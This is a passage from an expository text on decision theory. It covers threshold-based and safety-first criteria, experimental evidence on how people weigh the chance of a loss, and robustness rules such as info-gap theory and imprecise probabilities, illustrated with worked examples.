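| Product launch | $160,000 | $40,000 | 0.8 | $136,000 |

The probability criterion selects the contract, while maximising average profit selects the launch. The shop comes second on both criteria but looks like a sensible choice, because it is nearly as reliable as the contract, earns much more on average, and misses the threshold by only $10,000 when it fails. Several other criteria can justify choosing it.

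### A jump at the threshold

The simplest compromise is to subtract a fixed amount K from the average for the risk of failure. If W is the firm's profit and s is the level it needs, the firm maximises

$$E(W)-K\,P(W<s)$$

This applies the earlier penalty for failure to money. In the example, the launch is best if K is less than $100,000, the shop if K is between $100,000 and $430,000, and the contract if K is higher.

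Arzac gives a good argument for this formula, using a theorem of Harry Markowitz about investors who care only about their average wealth and their probability of ruin. If such an investor also accepts the axioms of expected utility, this formula is the only one that can represent their preferences.

To see why, suppose the ruin level is $100. The investor must be indifferent between $150 for certain and an even gamble between $100 and $200, because the averages are the same and neither option risks ruin. The same is true of any other gamble above the ruin level, so utility is a straight line there. By similar reasoning, it is also a straight line below. An even gamble between $50 and $150 has the same average and the same probability of ruin as one between $49 and $151, so the investor must be indifferent between these too. A dollar lost below the ruin level therefore matters as much as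 a dollar gained above it, and the two lines have the same slope. The investor can choose only the size of the jump between them, K.

An investor with this utility function avoids the problem Roy's safety-first rule had with the certain $91. If a portfolio averages $105 but has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the investor takes the $91 only if avoiding disaster is worth more than $14 million. Arzac proves that an investor who starts above the ruin level always puts some money into a favourable asset and refuses any fair gamble that risks ruin.

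Below the ruin level, the same investor will accept any fair gamble that might lift them out of ruin. Markowitz considered this a limitation of the formula. Arzac replied that someone below subsistence level may be better off gambling, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors in support.

The amounts on each side of the threshold don't have to count in proportion to their size. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, start with any ordinary utility function v and add separate weights for success and failure:

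$$V=\sum_i p_i\,v(x_i)+\mu^{+}P(\text{success})-\mu^{-}P(\text{failure})$$

Here the decision leads to outcome x<sub>i</sub> with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are at least 0. This is equivalent to expected utility with a jump in the utility function. The function adds μ⁺ to v for every success and subtracts μ⁻ for every failure, so it jumps by μ⁺ + μ⁻ at the threshold. If v is constant, only the probabilities of success and failure matter. If both weights are 0, the threshold has no special importance.

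When every outcome is either a success or a failure, the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1, and only the sum of the weights on them affects the choice between two gambles. So a person's choices between such gambles can show that they care about crossing the threshold, but not whether they are attracted to success or repelled by failure.

### Safety first, then the average

The firm may not want to put a price on losing its loan. It could maximise average profit under a chance constraint instead, but that gives no answer if every project is too risky. Roumasset points out that this can easily happen in farming.

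Roumasset's lexicographic safety-first rule fills the gap. Let F<sub>i</sub> be the probability that farming technique i leaves the family below a disaster level of income, and let α be the risk that the family finds acceptable. The technique's safety score is

$$V_i=1-\max(\alpha,F_i)$$

The farmer chooses the technique with the highest safety score and breaks ties by expected profit. All techniques with a risk of α or less tie for the highest score. If every technique has a risk above α, the farmer takes the least risky one.

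With α = 0.2, the firm would choose the launch, because all three projects are safe enough and the launch has the highest average. It would choose the shop with α = 0.1 and the contract with α = 0.05. With α = 0.01, no project is safe enough, but the firm would still choose the contract.

A farmer's disaster level comes from the family's needs and urgent debts. A family that has to sell its water buffalo, for example, may be unable to prepare its land and could lose the right to farm it. Roumasset applies the rule to rice growing in the Philippines and rejects the theory that fear of loss kept farmers from using fertiliser. Fertiliser makes profits more variable but doesn't necessarily make a disastrous year more likely.

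The rule ranks every technique, but no expected-utility function can reproduce the ranking. With α = 0.1, the firm prefers the shop to the contract and the contract to the launch. By the continuity axiom, some mixture of the shop and the launch should be as good as the contract. But a mixture that gives the launch with probability ε, and the shop otherwise, fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1ε. For any ε above zero, this exceeds the limit, so the mixture is worse than the contract. If ε is zero, the firm has the shop, which is better than the contract.

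No numerical score can represent this ranking, even if the score isn't an expected utility. For each failure probability f above α, imagine two gambles that fail with probability f, one averaging $100 and the other $101. The second must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different values of f can't overlap, because both gambles with the lower f rank above both with the higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every f would need a different fraction. That is impossible, because the fractions can be listed one by one and the real numbers between α and 1 can't.

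This impossibility doesn't affect a farmer with three techniques, who can number them 1 to 3. The abrupt cutoff at α is a more practical concern. A firm with a limit of 0.1 would reject a project with a 0.101 chance of failure and choose the shop, even if the project earned $10 million on average.

### How far a failure falls short

Neither the jump nor the safety score includes a separate penalty for how far a failure falls below the threshold. The jump formula counts that shortfall only through the average, where a dollar below the threshold matters as much as a dollar above it.

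One remedy within expected utility is to subtract a penalty for every dollar of shortfall. On average, the contract falls short by 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, the shop by $1,000 and the launch by $12,000. If each dollar of shortfall costs the firm an extra $1, the three projects score $99,500, $125,000 and $124,000, so the shop is best. Cost-risk analysis in climate policy similarly penalises overshooting a temperature limit.

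Banks and investors often use *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. (It is usually stated as a loss, but profits are easier to follow here.) The worst 10% of the contract's results are 5% at $0 and 5% at $110,000, so they average $55,000. The average is $90,000 for the shop and $40,000 for the launch.

This measure doesn't refer to the firm's target. David Brown and Melvyn Sim, who work in operations research, reintroduced it with what they call *satisficing measures*. Such a measure gives the highest score to any decision certain to reach the target and the lowest to any certain to miss it, and it never lowers a decision's score for doing better. The probability of success is one example. Another, based on conditional value-at-risk, gives a decision the score 1 − β, where β is the smallest share of worst cases whose average reaches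 the target.

For the contract, the worst 5% of results are $0. To bring the average up to $100,000, we have to include another 50% at $110,000, since 0.5 × 110,000/0.55 = 100,000. So β is 0.55 and the score is 0.45.

| Project | Probability of success | Average of the worst 10% | Score, 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair contract | 0.95 | $55,000 | 0.45 |
| New shop | 0.9 | $90,000 | 0.87 |
| Product launch | 0.8 | $40,000 | 0.6 |

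The contract falls from first place to last. It rarely misses the target, but it misses by a lot when it does. Its successes beat the target by only $10,000, so it takes many successes to offset one failure.

The new score also handles diversification better. If the firm took half-shares in two independent repair contracts, it would reach $100,000 only if both succeeded, so its probability of success would fall from 0.95 to about 0.9. Splitting is therefore worse by the probability criterion, even though it cuts the chance of earning nothing from 5% to 0.25%. The score based on conditional value-at-risk stays at 0.45. It would be strange for a measure of safety to fall when the firm spreads its risks, so this is an advantage, at least for firms that suffer more from a larger shortfall. If the bank calls in the loan whether the firm is $1 or $100,000 short, and nothing else matters, the probability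 of success is still the right measure.

### Attitudes to risk that reverse

One sign that someone has a threshold is that their attitude to risk changes around it. Suppose a person's utility is the number of dollars they gain, plus 10 if they don't lose money. They can either take a gamble between winning $10 and losing $10, or accept its average for certain.

The person gambles when likely to lose and takes the gamble's average for certain when likely to win. If the chance of winning is 0.25, the average is a loss of $5, which has utility −5. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−10) = −2.5, so the person gambles. If the chance of winning is 0.75, the average is a gain of $5, which has utility 15. The gamble has an expected utility of only 12.5, so the person takes the $5.

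Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, define a threshold by such reversals. They keep all the axioms of expected utility and describe four attitudes, each involving a switch between seeking and avoiding risk for gambles that cross the threshold. They then prove what the utility function must look like near the threshold. When the function has no jump, the results are as follows.

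| Attitude | Gambles when success is | Utility function near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failure avoidance | unlikely | convex below, and steeper just below than just above |
| Success attachment | unlikely | concave above, and steeper just above than just below |
| Failure acceptance | likely | concave below, and steeper just above than just below |
| Success seeking | likely | convex above, and steeper just below than just above |

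A person who avoids failure will gamble for even the smallest success if failure is likely enough. A person attached to success will gamble to avoid even the smallest failure. A person has both attitudes if the function jumps at the threshold. Without a jump, nobody can have both at the same threshold, because one requires the function to become flatter there and the other steeper.

In *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (*loss aversion*). Alaoui and Penta show that the theory's usual utility curve, which bends at zero but has no jump, is a special case of failure avoidance. Both a bend and a jump can therefore make people gamble when they are behind and play safe when they are ahead, so the two explanations are easy to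 confuse. They differ for outcomes very close to zero, where losing one cent is almost as good as winning one cent if the curve only bends, but distinctly worse if it jumps.

### Choosing which outcome to improve

Payne (2005), in *It is Whether You Win or Lose*, asked 375 people to imagine owning a gamble that paid $100, $50, $0, −$25 or −$50, each with probability 0.2. They could improve it by adding money to one outcome or another. A given sum raises the average by the same amount whichever outcome it is added to. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last should add it to the worst outcome. But adding it to the $0 outcome raises the overall chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6.

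Respondents were most sensitive to changes that made a gain more likely or a loss less likely. In a second study, with 151 people, they were sensitive to changes that reduced the chance of a loss even when those changes lowered the expected value.

*Separate Neural Mechanisms Underlie Choices and Strategic Preferences in Risky Decision Making* (Venkatraman, Payne and colleagues, 2009) used similar five-outcome gambles and found the same bias in two experiments with 128 and 71 young adults, and again with 23 people in a brain scanner. When both improvements had the same expected value, the people in the scanner chose, about 70% of the time, the one that raised the overall chance of winning. This share changed when one improvement had a higher expected value, so they also took the amounts into account.

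The 70% is an overall figure, and people differed widely. Some nearly always improved the chance of winning, some nearly always improved the largest gain or the largest loss, and others switched. People were fairly consistent between the two halves of the experiment (a correlation of 0.61). Those who described themselves as maximisers were less likely to improve the chance of winning, which fits Simon's contrast between maximising and satisficing. Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel (2014), in *An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions*, added eye-tracking data in three further studies. They concluded that people often favour the chance of winning as a shortcut for complex gambles, though this depends on the person and the context.

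In many of these choices, only improving a middle outcome makes winning more likely, but people might choose that improvement because it looks like a compromise between the extremes. *Variability in Decision Strategies Across Description-based and Experience-based Decision Making* (Yoon, Vo and Venkatraman, 2017) tested this with 69 students and gambles that had three equally likely outcomes. In one problem, the outcomes were 55, −15 and −65, and students chose whether to add 20 to the top, middle or bottom one. Adding it to the middle outcome turned a loss into a gain, whereas in other problems improving the middle outcome did not change its sign.

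Averaged over four problems of each kind, 57% of choices went to the middle option when it made winning more likely and 37% when it didn't. Choosing at random would give 33%. So the chance of winning matters, although 56% chose the middle option in one of the control problems. When the students had to learn about the gambles by sampling outcomes instead of reading a description, the figures were 42% and 29%. In that format, the average outcome that students had experienced predicted their choices best.

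### Losing fifty cents

These gambles all have a sizeable amount of money at stake near the threshold. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, made the amounts close to zero very small, to separate a jump from a bend. The main choice, which 141 students faced, was between two lotteries with four equally likely outcomes, in euros:

| Lottery | Outcomes | Chance of a loss | Average |
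|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 0.25 | 2.13 |
| HIGH | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 0.75 | 3.63 |

HIGH has the higher average, the smaller maximum loss and the larger maximum gain, yet 68.8% of the students chose LOW. A modest jump would explain this. LOW's probability of avoiding a loss is 0.5 higher and its average is €1.50 lower, so someone who otherwise cares only about the average will prefer LOW if the jump is worth more than €3.

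Zeisberger then shifted the small outcomes so that both lotteries had the same chance of a loss. The share choosing LOW fell to 41.8% when both had a 0.75 chance of a loss and to 51.1% when both had a 0.25 chance.

People's sensitivity to money might instead fall off very quickly as amounts grow, which would make small losses and gains matter a lot without a jump. Zeisberger argues that the two control choices rule this out as the only explanation, though the evidence comes mainly from the first. According to Zeisberger's calculations, a person with such strongly diminishing sensitivity would still prefer LOW when both lotteries had a 0.75 chance of a loss, but most students didn't. When both had a 0.25 chance, such a person would prefer HIGH, so the fall to 51.1% fits either explanation.

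The preference for LOW persisted when 47 students made the same kind of choice 50 times, with smaller amounts. They chose LOW 74.3% of the time in the first ten rounds and 72.9% in the last ten. Among 54 students who had to discover the outcomes themselves, the share rose from 53.0% to 61.8%, though the 61.8% narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

*No aspiration to win?* (Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, 2015) reached the opposite conclusion. Two experiments designed to detect a jump at zero found no support for one, in either simple or complex lotteries. Diecidue and van de Ven had proposed the jump model seven years earlier, so the result is harder to dismiss as the work of sceptics.

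### Why the experiments disagree

The complexity of the gambles may well have strengthened the effect in the earlier studies. As Zeisberger points out, choosing between two gambles with five outcomes each means taking in 20 numbers, and counting the wins is an easy way to cope. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because Zeisberger found the effect with simpler lotteries, and Diecidue and colleagues didn't find it even with complex ones.

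The task may matter too. Most of the positive results come from people choosing between gambles, whereas in the 2015 experiments, according to Zeisberger, people stated the certain amount they considered as good as a gamble. People who have to name an amount may be more likely to think about amounts. No experiment described here compares the two tasks directly, so this is only a conjecture.

Diecidue and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The results fit prospect theory, which has no jump, but they also fit a population in which people have jumps at different amounts. One participant might want to avoid a loss, another to win at least $5 and a third to cover the bus fare home. If 100 people had thresholds spread evenly between −$50 and $50, only about one of them would have a jump within any given one-dollar interval, and the average utility function would look smooth. An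 uncertain threshold has the same smoothing effect, but here the uncertainty is about which person the experimenter has recruited.

Studies outside the laboratory have the same difficulty, because researchers must guess where the threshold lies. *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success, and Stock Returns* reports that stocks with a high probability of success have lower expected returns, even after controlling for common risk factors. This would happen if investors paid extra for a good chance of success. Alaoui and Penta mention suggestive findings about marathon runners and a well-known study of fund managers whose behaviour seems to change around a benchmark return. They caution that the managers' pay may jump at the benchmark, in which case the managers could be maximising ordinary expected utility.

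The experiments together make it likely that many people give some extra weight to the chance of coming out ahead. People also respond to expected value, so there is little evidence that anyone considers only that chance.

### How people choose and how they should

Many people care about the chance of a loss, but that doesn't make it reasonable to do so. In Zeisberger's main experiment, students started with €50, and the only difference between finishing with €49.50 and finishing with €50.50 was the one euro. The firm has a reason to treat $99,999 differently from $100,000, because its bank does. A student who hates losing might still have a reason to choose LOW, but that reason would have to outweigh the €1.50 that LOW costs on average.

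Another of Zeisberger's experiments suggests that some of this behaviour is a mistake even for people who want to come out ahead. Seventy-four students each received 20 Swiss francs and decided how much of their money to invest in each of 25 rounds. Half could invest in a version of LOW, which returned −13%, +0.5%, +1% or +13%, and the others in a version of HIGH, which returned −8%, −1%, −0.5% or +16%. In the last ten rounds, students with LOW invested an average of 67.8% of their money, while those with HIGH invested 38.5%.

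HIGH loses money in three rounds out of four, but over 25 rounds the large gains outweigh the losses. Someone who invested everything in every round would have a probability of about 0.75 of finishing with more than 20 francs under HIGH, compared with 0.49 under LOW. For any final amount, this investor would have at least as good a chance of reaching it under HIGH as under LOW.

The students didn't realise this. A week later, Zeisberger asked them how much they would expect to end up with if they invested everything in every round. The median answers were 24.5 francs for LOW and 23 for HIGH, but the correct figures are 22 and 29.9. A person who wants the best chance of finishing ahead has to apply the probability criterion to the final result, because trying to avoid a loss in each round can lead them to the investment that is less likely to leave them ahead.

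## When the probabilities cannot be trusted

Zeisberger's students knew the odds of every investment. Outside the laboratory an agent often has to guess them, and p(d) is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference between known and unknown odds with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. An agent who needs a red ball has a 0.5 chance with the first urn, but the proportion of red balls in the second could be anything from 0 to 1. Researchers speak of *deep uncertainty* when the people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are. Under several other rules, an agent still aims to meet the requirements but needs less information about the probabilities.

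### Comparing the worlds that decisions cover

Even if the dinner host has no idea how likely each guest is to come, some menus are clearly worse than others. Red wine with beef works only if Grandgousier and Pantagruel both stay away. Red wine with turkey works in that case too, and also when Grandgousier comes and Pantagruel doesn't, so a host who only wants to satisfy the constraints has no reason to serve beef.

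In their 1996 paper, Fargier and colleagues call a decision *undominated* if no other decision covers all the same worlds and at least one more. Only two of the six menus, red wine with turkey and white wine with fish, are undominated.

A *universal* decision covers every world that any decision could cover. This is less demanding than the strong universal decision described earlier, which must work in every possible world. If Pantagruel is certain to come, for example, white wine with fish is universal. It fails when Gargantua comes too, but so does every other menu. A universal decision has the highest probability of being feasible however likely each world is, so the host wouldn't need to estimate those probabilities.

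Many problems have no universal decision. Fargier and colleagues give an example with 12 possible worlds. Eleven of the worlds each have a decision that works, but no single decision works in all 11.

Comparing covered worlds tests whether a ranking holds for every possible assignment of probabilities. If decision a covers every world that b covers, then p(a) is at least as high as p(b) for any probabilities. But if b covers even one world that a misses, b would be better if that world were certain. So two decisions are incomparable whenever each covers a world that the other misses, which is why there are usually several undominated decisions. For example, a decision that works in 999 of 1,000 worlds is incomparable with one that works only in the remaining world.

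Sometimes the only extra information the agent needs is which of two events is more likely. Turkey works if Pantagruel stays away and fish works if Gargantua stays away, so turkey is more likely to succeed exactly when Gargantua is more likely to come than Pantagruel. A host who knows which of them is keener on dinners can choose without estimating either probability.

### Counting scenarios

A host who doesn't know even that much could count scenarios and choose the decision that succeeds in the largest share of them. This rule is called the *domain criterion*, a name that comes from work by Martin Starr in the 1960s. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues recommend measures of this kind when there is a firm requirement, such as a city's water supply meeting demand. If the possible futures form a continuous range, the share is a proportion of that range, and analysts usually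 estimate it from a sample of scenarios.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) explains that Starr's original rule differed from the modern version. It considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the scenarios, weights them all equally, and selects the decision that maximises expected utility under the largest share of them. Suppose a stall can sell ice cream, which earns $10 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, or umbrellas, which earn $6 on a wet day and nothing on a dry one. Ice cream has the higher expected profit if the probability of a dry day is above 3/8. That is true for 5/8 of the possible probabilities, so Starr's original rule selects ice cream. If the stall needs to earn $5, each product succeeds in one of the two scenarios, so the modern version ranks them equally.

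The modern version also ties turkey with fish, because each works in four of the eight worlds. But the count depends on how the host describes the worlds. Suppose Pantagruel, if he comes, may or may not bring his dog. The dog makes no difference to the food, but the four worlds with Pantagruel become eight, for a total of 12. Turkey still works in four worlds, while fish now works in six.

The fraction of scenarios that satisfy a constraint can depend on how the scenarios are described, however finely they are divided. Suppose a driver has to travel 60 km in at most 1.5 hours, and knows only that the average speed will be between 30 and 60 km/h. The driver will arrive on time at 40 km/h or more, which is 2/3 of the range of speeds. But these speeds correspond to journey times between 1 and 2 hours, and the driver arrives on time in only 1/2 of that range. The fractions differ because going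 from 30 to 40 km/h saves half an hour, while saving another half-hour takes a further 20 km/h. If a train would be on time in 0.6 of its scenarios, the driver should take the car when counting by speed and the train when counting by time.

Counting scenarios therefore means treating them as equally likely, which makes the domain criterion a special case of the probability criterion. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this in a 1972 paper, which measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable long-term outcomes it leaves open. Rosenhead and colleagues noted that this is the same as giving every outcome equal probability, and a utility of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. An agent with no basis for estimating probabilities also has no basis for assuming that they are equal, and Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is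 hard to escape.

The choice of scenarios may do less harm in practice than these examples suggest. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) reports a case study in which the choice significantly affected how robust each solution appeared but had little effect on how the solutions ranked. An agent can check this by repeating the count with several reasonable sets of scenarios. If the same decision comes out best every time, the agent doesn't need to know which set is right.

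### How wrong the estimate can be

*Info-gap decision theory*, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate instead of a list of scenarios. The agent sets a requirement and asks how far the truth could be from the estimate before a decision might fail to meet it. The answer is the decision's *robustness*:

$$\text{robustness}(d)=\text{the largest } h \text{ such that } d \text{ succeeds for every error of size } h \text{ or less}$$

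An agent who chooses the decision with the greatest robustness is *robust satisficing*.

Suppose an investor can choose between a new venture, with an estimated return of 10, and an established business, with an estimated return of 7. The venture's estimate is less reliable, so if errors can be as large as h, the venture might return as little as 10 − 4h and the business 7 − h. An option's robustness is the largest h at which its worst case still meets a required return r, which is (10 − r)/4 for the venture and 7 − r for the business.

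| Required return | Robustness of the venture | Robustness of the business | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 2 | Business |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 8 | 0.5 | None: its estimate is too low | Venture |

The more robust choice switches from the business to the venture when the required return rises above 6. Below 6, the business is more robust because its estimate is less prone to error. Above 6, its estimated return is either too close to the requirement or below it. An info-gap text that Sniedovich (2022) reviews calls this kind of choice an "innovation dilemma". The text also points out that requiring the full predicted return leaves no margin for error. If the investor required a return of 10, any shortfall from the estimate would make the venture fail.

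*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) argues that robust satisficing is often the right standard for a rational agent. Its main example is a student choosing a college. To maximise expected utility, the student would need probabilities for how good the teaching will be, whether a favourite subject will still matter in two years, and how it will feel to live there. Schwartz and colleagues say that these probabilities may mean very little, and that inventing them because a theory requires them can mislead the student.

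This argument differs from Simon's, which rested on people's limited ability to calculate and so left open the possibility that an agent without that limit should maximise. Schwartz and colleagues say that the missing information isn't available to anyone, so being able to calculate better wouldn't help. They therefore present robust satisficing as a standard for good decisions, not a shortcut for people who can't meet a higher one.

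Schwartz and colleagues say that an agent can decide what is robust without probabilities. Suppose Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one. If one biologist left, the student could still study the subject at Brown but not at Swarthmore. The student can see that Brown could lose more staff than Swarthmore and still be acceptable, without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

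That doesn't necessarily make Brown the safer choice. If Brown were about to close its biology department, all three might leave while the one at Swarthmore stayed. The number of departures each college can withstand is a good guide to the student's prospects only if departures are about equally likely at both.

### When robustness tracks the probability of success

Ben-Haim (2011) proved a theorem that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness to be equivalent to the probability of success. When these conditions hold, an agent can maximise that probability without knowing what it is.

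Suppose the venture returns 10 + 4Z and the business returns 7 + Z, where Z is an error whose distribution is unknown but the same for both. The venture returns at least r if Z is no lower than −(10 − r)/4, and the business does so if Z is no lower than −(7 − r). These limits are the negatives of the two robustness values. The more robust investment therefore has the lower limit, so it is at least as likely to return r or more, whatever the distribution of Z. Robustness here has the same form as Roy's ratio (μ − t)/σ, with the estimates in place of the means and the error rates 4 and 1 in place of the standard deviations.

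The more robust option may not be the more likely to succeed if the errors in the two estimates follow different patterns. With a required return of 5, the business is more robust. But suppose it has a 0.2 chance of falling more than 2 short of its estimate, while the venture has a 0.05 chance of falling more than 5 short. The venture is then more likely to succeed. To use robustness as a guide to the probability of success, the investor has to believe that a shortfall of 4 from the venture is about as likely as a shortfall of 1 from the business. This is still a judgement about likelihood, but it is much easier to make than a full forecast.

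Even when the errors follow the same pattern, robustness can't rank decisions whose estimates all miss the requirement. If the investor needs a return of 12, neither investment has any robustness, but the probability criterion still favours the venture because it needs Z to be at least 0.5, while the business needs Z to be at least 5. Robust satisficing therefore gives no guidance to an agent who can succeed only by luck, like the gambler with the debt.

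*Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) applies the theorem to finance and to animals looking for food. An animal can't calculate its chance of finding enough to eat, but if the theorem's conditions hold, a habit of choosing robust food sources will still improve its chance of survival.

### What lies beyond the first failure

Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, objects that its measure of robustness is only local. Schwartz and colleagues describe the aim as getting a good enough outcome under the widest range of possible futures. In a review of their article, part of *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich replies that the theory measures the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure, not the range of futures in which the outcome is good enough.

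Suppose an engineer is choosing a pump that will run at an unknown speed between 0 and 100 revolutions per second, with a best estimate of 50. Pump X works at every speed except between 51 and 52, where vibration destroys it. Pump Y works only between 45 and 55.

| | Share of speeds at which it works | Robustness if the estimate is 50 | Robustness if the estimate is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump X | 0.99 | 1 | 31 |
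| Pump Y | 0.1 | 5 | None |

Robust satisficing selects X if the estimate is 20 but Y if it is 50, even though Y fails at nine-tenths of the possible speeds. Choosing Y is reasonable if the estimate of 50 is good, since a speed near 50 is then much more likely than one near 90. But info-gap theory is supposed to help when the estimate may be badly wrong, and then the engineer has little reason to focus so much on the speeds closest to it. Sniedovich (2012) calls this focus an incautious way to treat severe uncertainty.

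Defenders can answer that the theory sets no upper limit on h. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes Ben-Haim and Jeske as saying that the size of the possible error is unknown and unbounded. The method therefore doesn't assume that errors are small, and a decision scores higher if it withstands large ones. This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory considers only small errors, but it doesn't help Pump X, because the calculation stops at the first failure, at 51, and doesn't count the fact that X works at every speed above 52.

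Another possible reply is that an agent could keep the aim of robust satisficing but measure the range of acceptable futures in some other way. Sniedovich anticipates this and says the proposed standard would then be redundant, because researchers have had such methods since at least 1972. But the 1972 method, by Rosenhead and colleagues, treats all outcomes as equally likely, so an agent who abandons the estimate for that method has to defend the equal weights instead.

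The other main dispute is whether robust satisficing is new. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* classifies it as a simple case of Abraham Wald's *maximin* rule, under which the agent chooses the decision with the best worst case. In this version of maximin, the worst-case score for a decision and an error size h is h if the decision succeeds for every error up to h, and 0 otherwise. Maximising this score over all decisions and all values of h gives the most robust decision. Schwartz and colleagues call the two rules cousins. They argue that an agent can't always say what the worst outcome is, and that the aim of robust satisficing is to get a good enough result in many circumstances, not to limit the damage in the worst one. Both sides have a point, because there is a worst case for each h but there may be none overall. An agent can therefore use robust satisficing where ordinary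 maximin can't be applied. The classification also doesn't settle whether robust satisficing is a good rule.

McPhail and colleagues agree with Sniedovich on the main point and exclude info-gap robustness as unsuited to deep uncertainty. They add that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every unknown factor. Suppose one building plan can survive a 20% rise in costs and a two-week delay, and another a 10% rise and a four-week delay. If one unit of h stands for 10% and one week, the first plan has a robustness of 2 and the second has 1. If it stands for 5% and two weeks, the figures are reversed. The agent has to decide how many weeks of delay are comparable to a given rise in costs, much as the driver had to choose between speed and time.

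Robust satisficing is more convincing when evidence supports the estimate. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, for example, applies it to decisions whose rewards depend on quantities the agent can partly predict from other information.

When the probability estimate is poor, it is often better to start by finding where a plan fails. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) report in *How should robustness be defined for water systems planning under change?* that studies of robustness have moved from expected utility towards methods that identify the scenarios in which a plan is vulnerable before assigning likelihoods. For Pump X, the engineer would then only have to judge whether the speed is likely to be between 51 and 52.

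### A range of probabilities

An agent often knows something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. It can then work with every probability distribution that fits the evidence. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several ways of doing this with a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. These are four of the six options in the example:

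| Option | Pays if heads | Pays if tails | Lowest expected pay | Highest expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure thing | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The bet on tails has the highest expected pay if the probability of heads is below 0.4, the mixed bet if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and the bet on heads if it is above 2/3. A cautious agent might maximise the lowest expected pay, which means taking the sure thing, although the sure thing is not the best option at any probability in the range. The agent could do better by choosing randomly between the bet on tails, with probability 0.2, and the mixed bet, with probability 0.8. Its expected pay would then be 2.4 however biased the coin was.

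Another rule, *maximality*, rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected payoff for every probability in the range. It rejects none of the four. *E-admissibility* keeps only the options that are best for at least one probability, so it rejects the sure thing but doesn't choose among the three bets. These rules avoid relying on an arbitrary probability, but the agent may still need another reason to choose.

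Shariatmadar (2022), in *Path Planning Problem under non-probabilistic Uncertainty*, applies the cautious rule to problems with constraints, such as planning routes for factory vehicles when travel times are uncertain. Suppose decision d is worth v(d) if it meets the constraints and L if it doesn't, where L is lower than the value of any success. Its expected utility is L + (v(d) − L)p(d). The worst distribution for d is the one that makes p(d) lowest, so the cautious agent maximises

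$$(v(d)-L)\;\underline{p}(d)$$

where p̲(d) is the lowest probability of feasibility that fits the evidence. If all successes are worth the same, the agent chooses the decision with the highest guaranteed probability of success.

In the dinner example, a failure is worth 0, a successful turkey dinner 10 and a successful beef dinner 30, and beef had the higher expected utility when the host knew the exact probabilities. Suppose the host now knows only that Grandgousier's probability of coming is between 0.5 and 0.7, that Pantagruel's is between 0.3 and 0.7, and that the two are independent. Turkey's lowest probability of success is 0.3, and beef's is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The lowest expected utility is therefore 10 × 0.3 = 3 for turkey and 30 × 0.09 = 2.7 for beef, so the cautious host serves turkey.

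Maximality wouldn't settle the choice between beef and turkey, because beef has the higher expected utility if Grandgousier's probability of coming is below 2/3 and turkey does if it is above. The probability criterion favours turkey for every probability in the range, because turkey satisfies the constraints in every world in which beef does and is more likely to satisfy them overall.

The cautious rule needs some evidence about the probabilities. If any probabilities are possible, a decision that fails in even one world has a lowest probability of feasibility of 0, because that world could have probability 1. All such decisions then tie, and the host can learn more by comparing the worlds in which each one is feasible.

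Mogensen and Thorstad object that the cautious rule lets a single extreme distribution determine the choice, however many others would lead to a different one. They consider an alternative that counts distributions. Starr's original rule chooses the decision that has the highest expected utility under the largest share of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad's version of robust satisficing chooses the decision whose expected utility is satisfactory under the largest share.

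Their argument for the second method is that it avoids splitting the vote. Suppose a government can choose a carbon tax or one of two similar policies that combine a tax with subsidies. The tax is best under 40% of the distributions, and each combined policy is best under 30%. If each distribution has one vote, the tax wins, even though 60% of them favour a combined policy. If both combined policies are satisfactory under that 60%, and the tax is satisfactory only under the other 40%, a combined policy wins under the second method. But the result depends on where the government sets the satisfactory level. If only the best policy counts as satisfactory, the two methods give the same result.

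Talking about 40% of the distributions also requires a way to measure their share, which looks like another hidden probability. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that if the evidence itself is vague, there may be no single correct distribution, so a distribution's weight in the vote need not be the probability that it is correct. This answer doesn't work when the agent counts worlds, because exactly one world is real. It also doesn't suit the many writers on deep uncertainty who say that the probabilities exist but are unknown.

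## What happens when the agent can learn first

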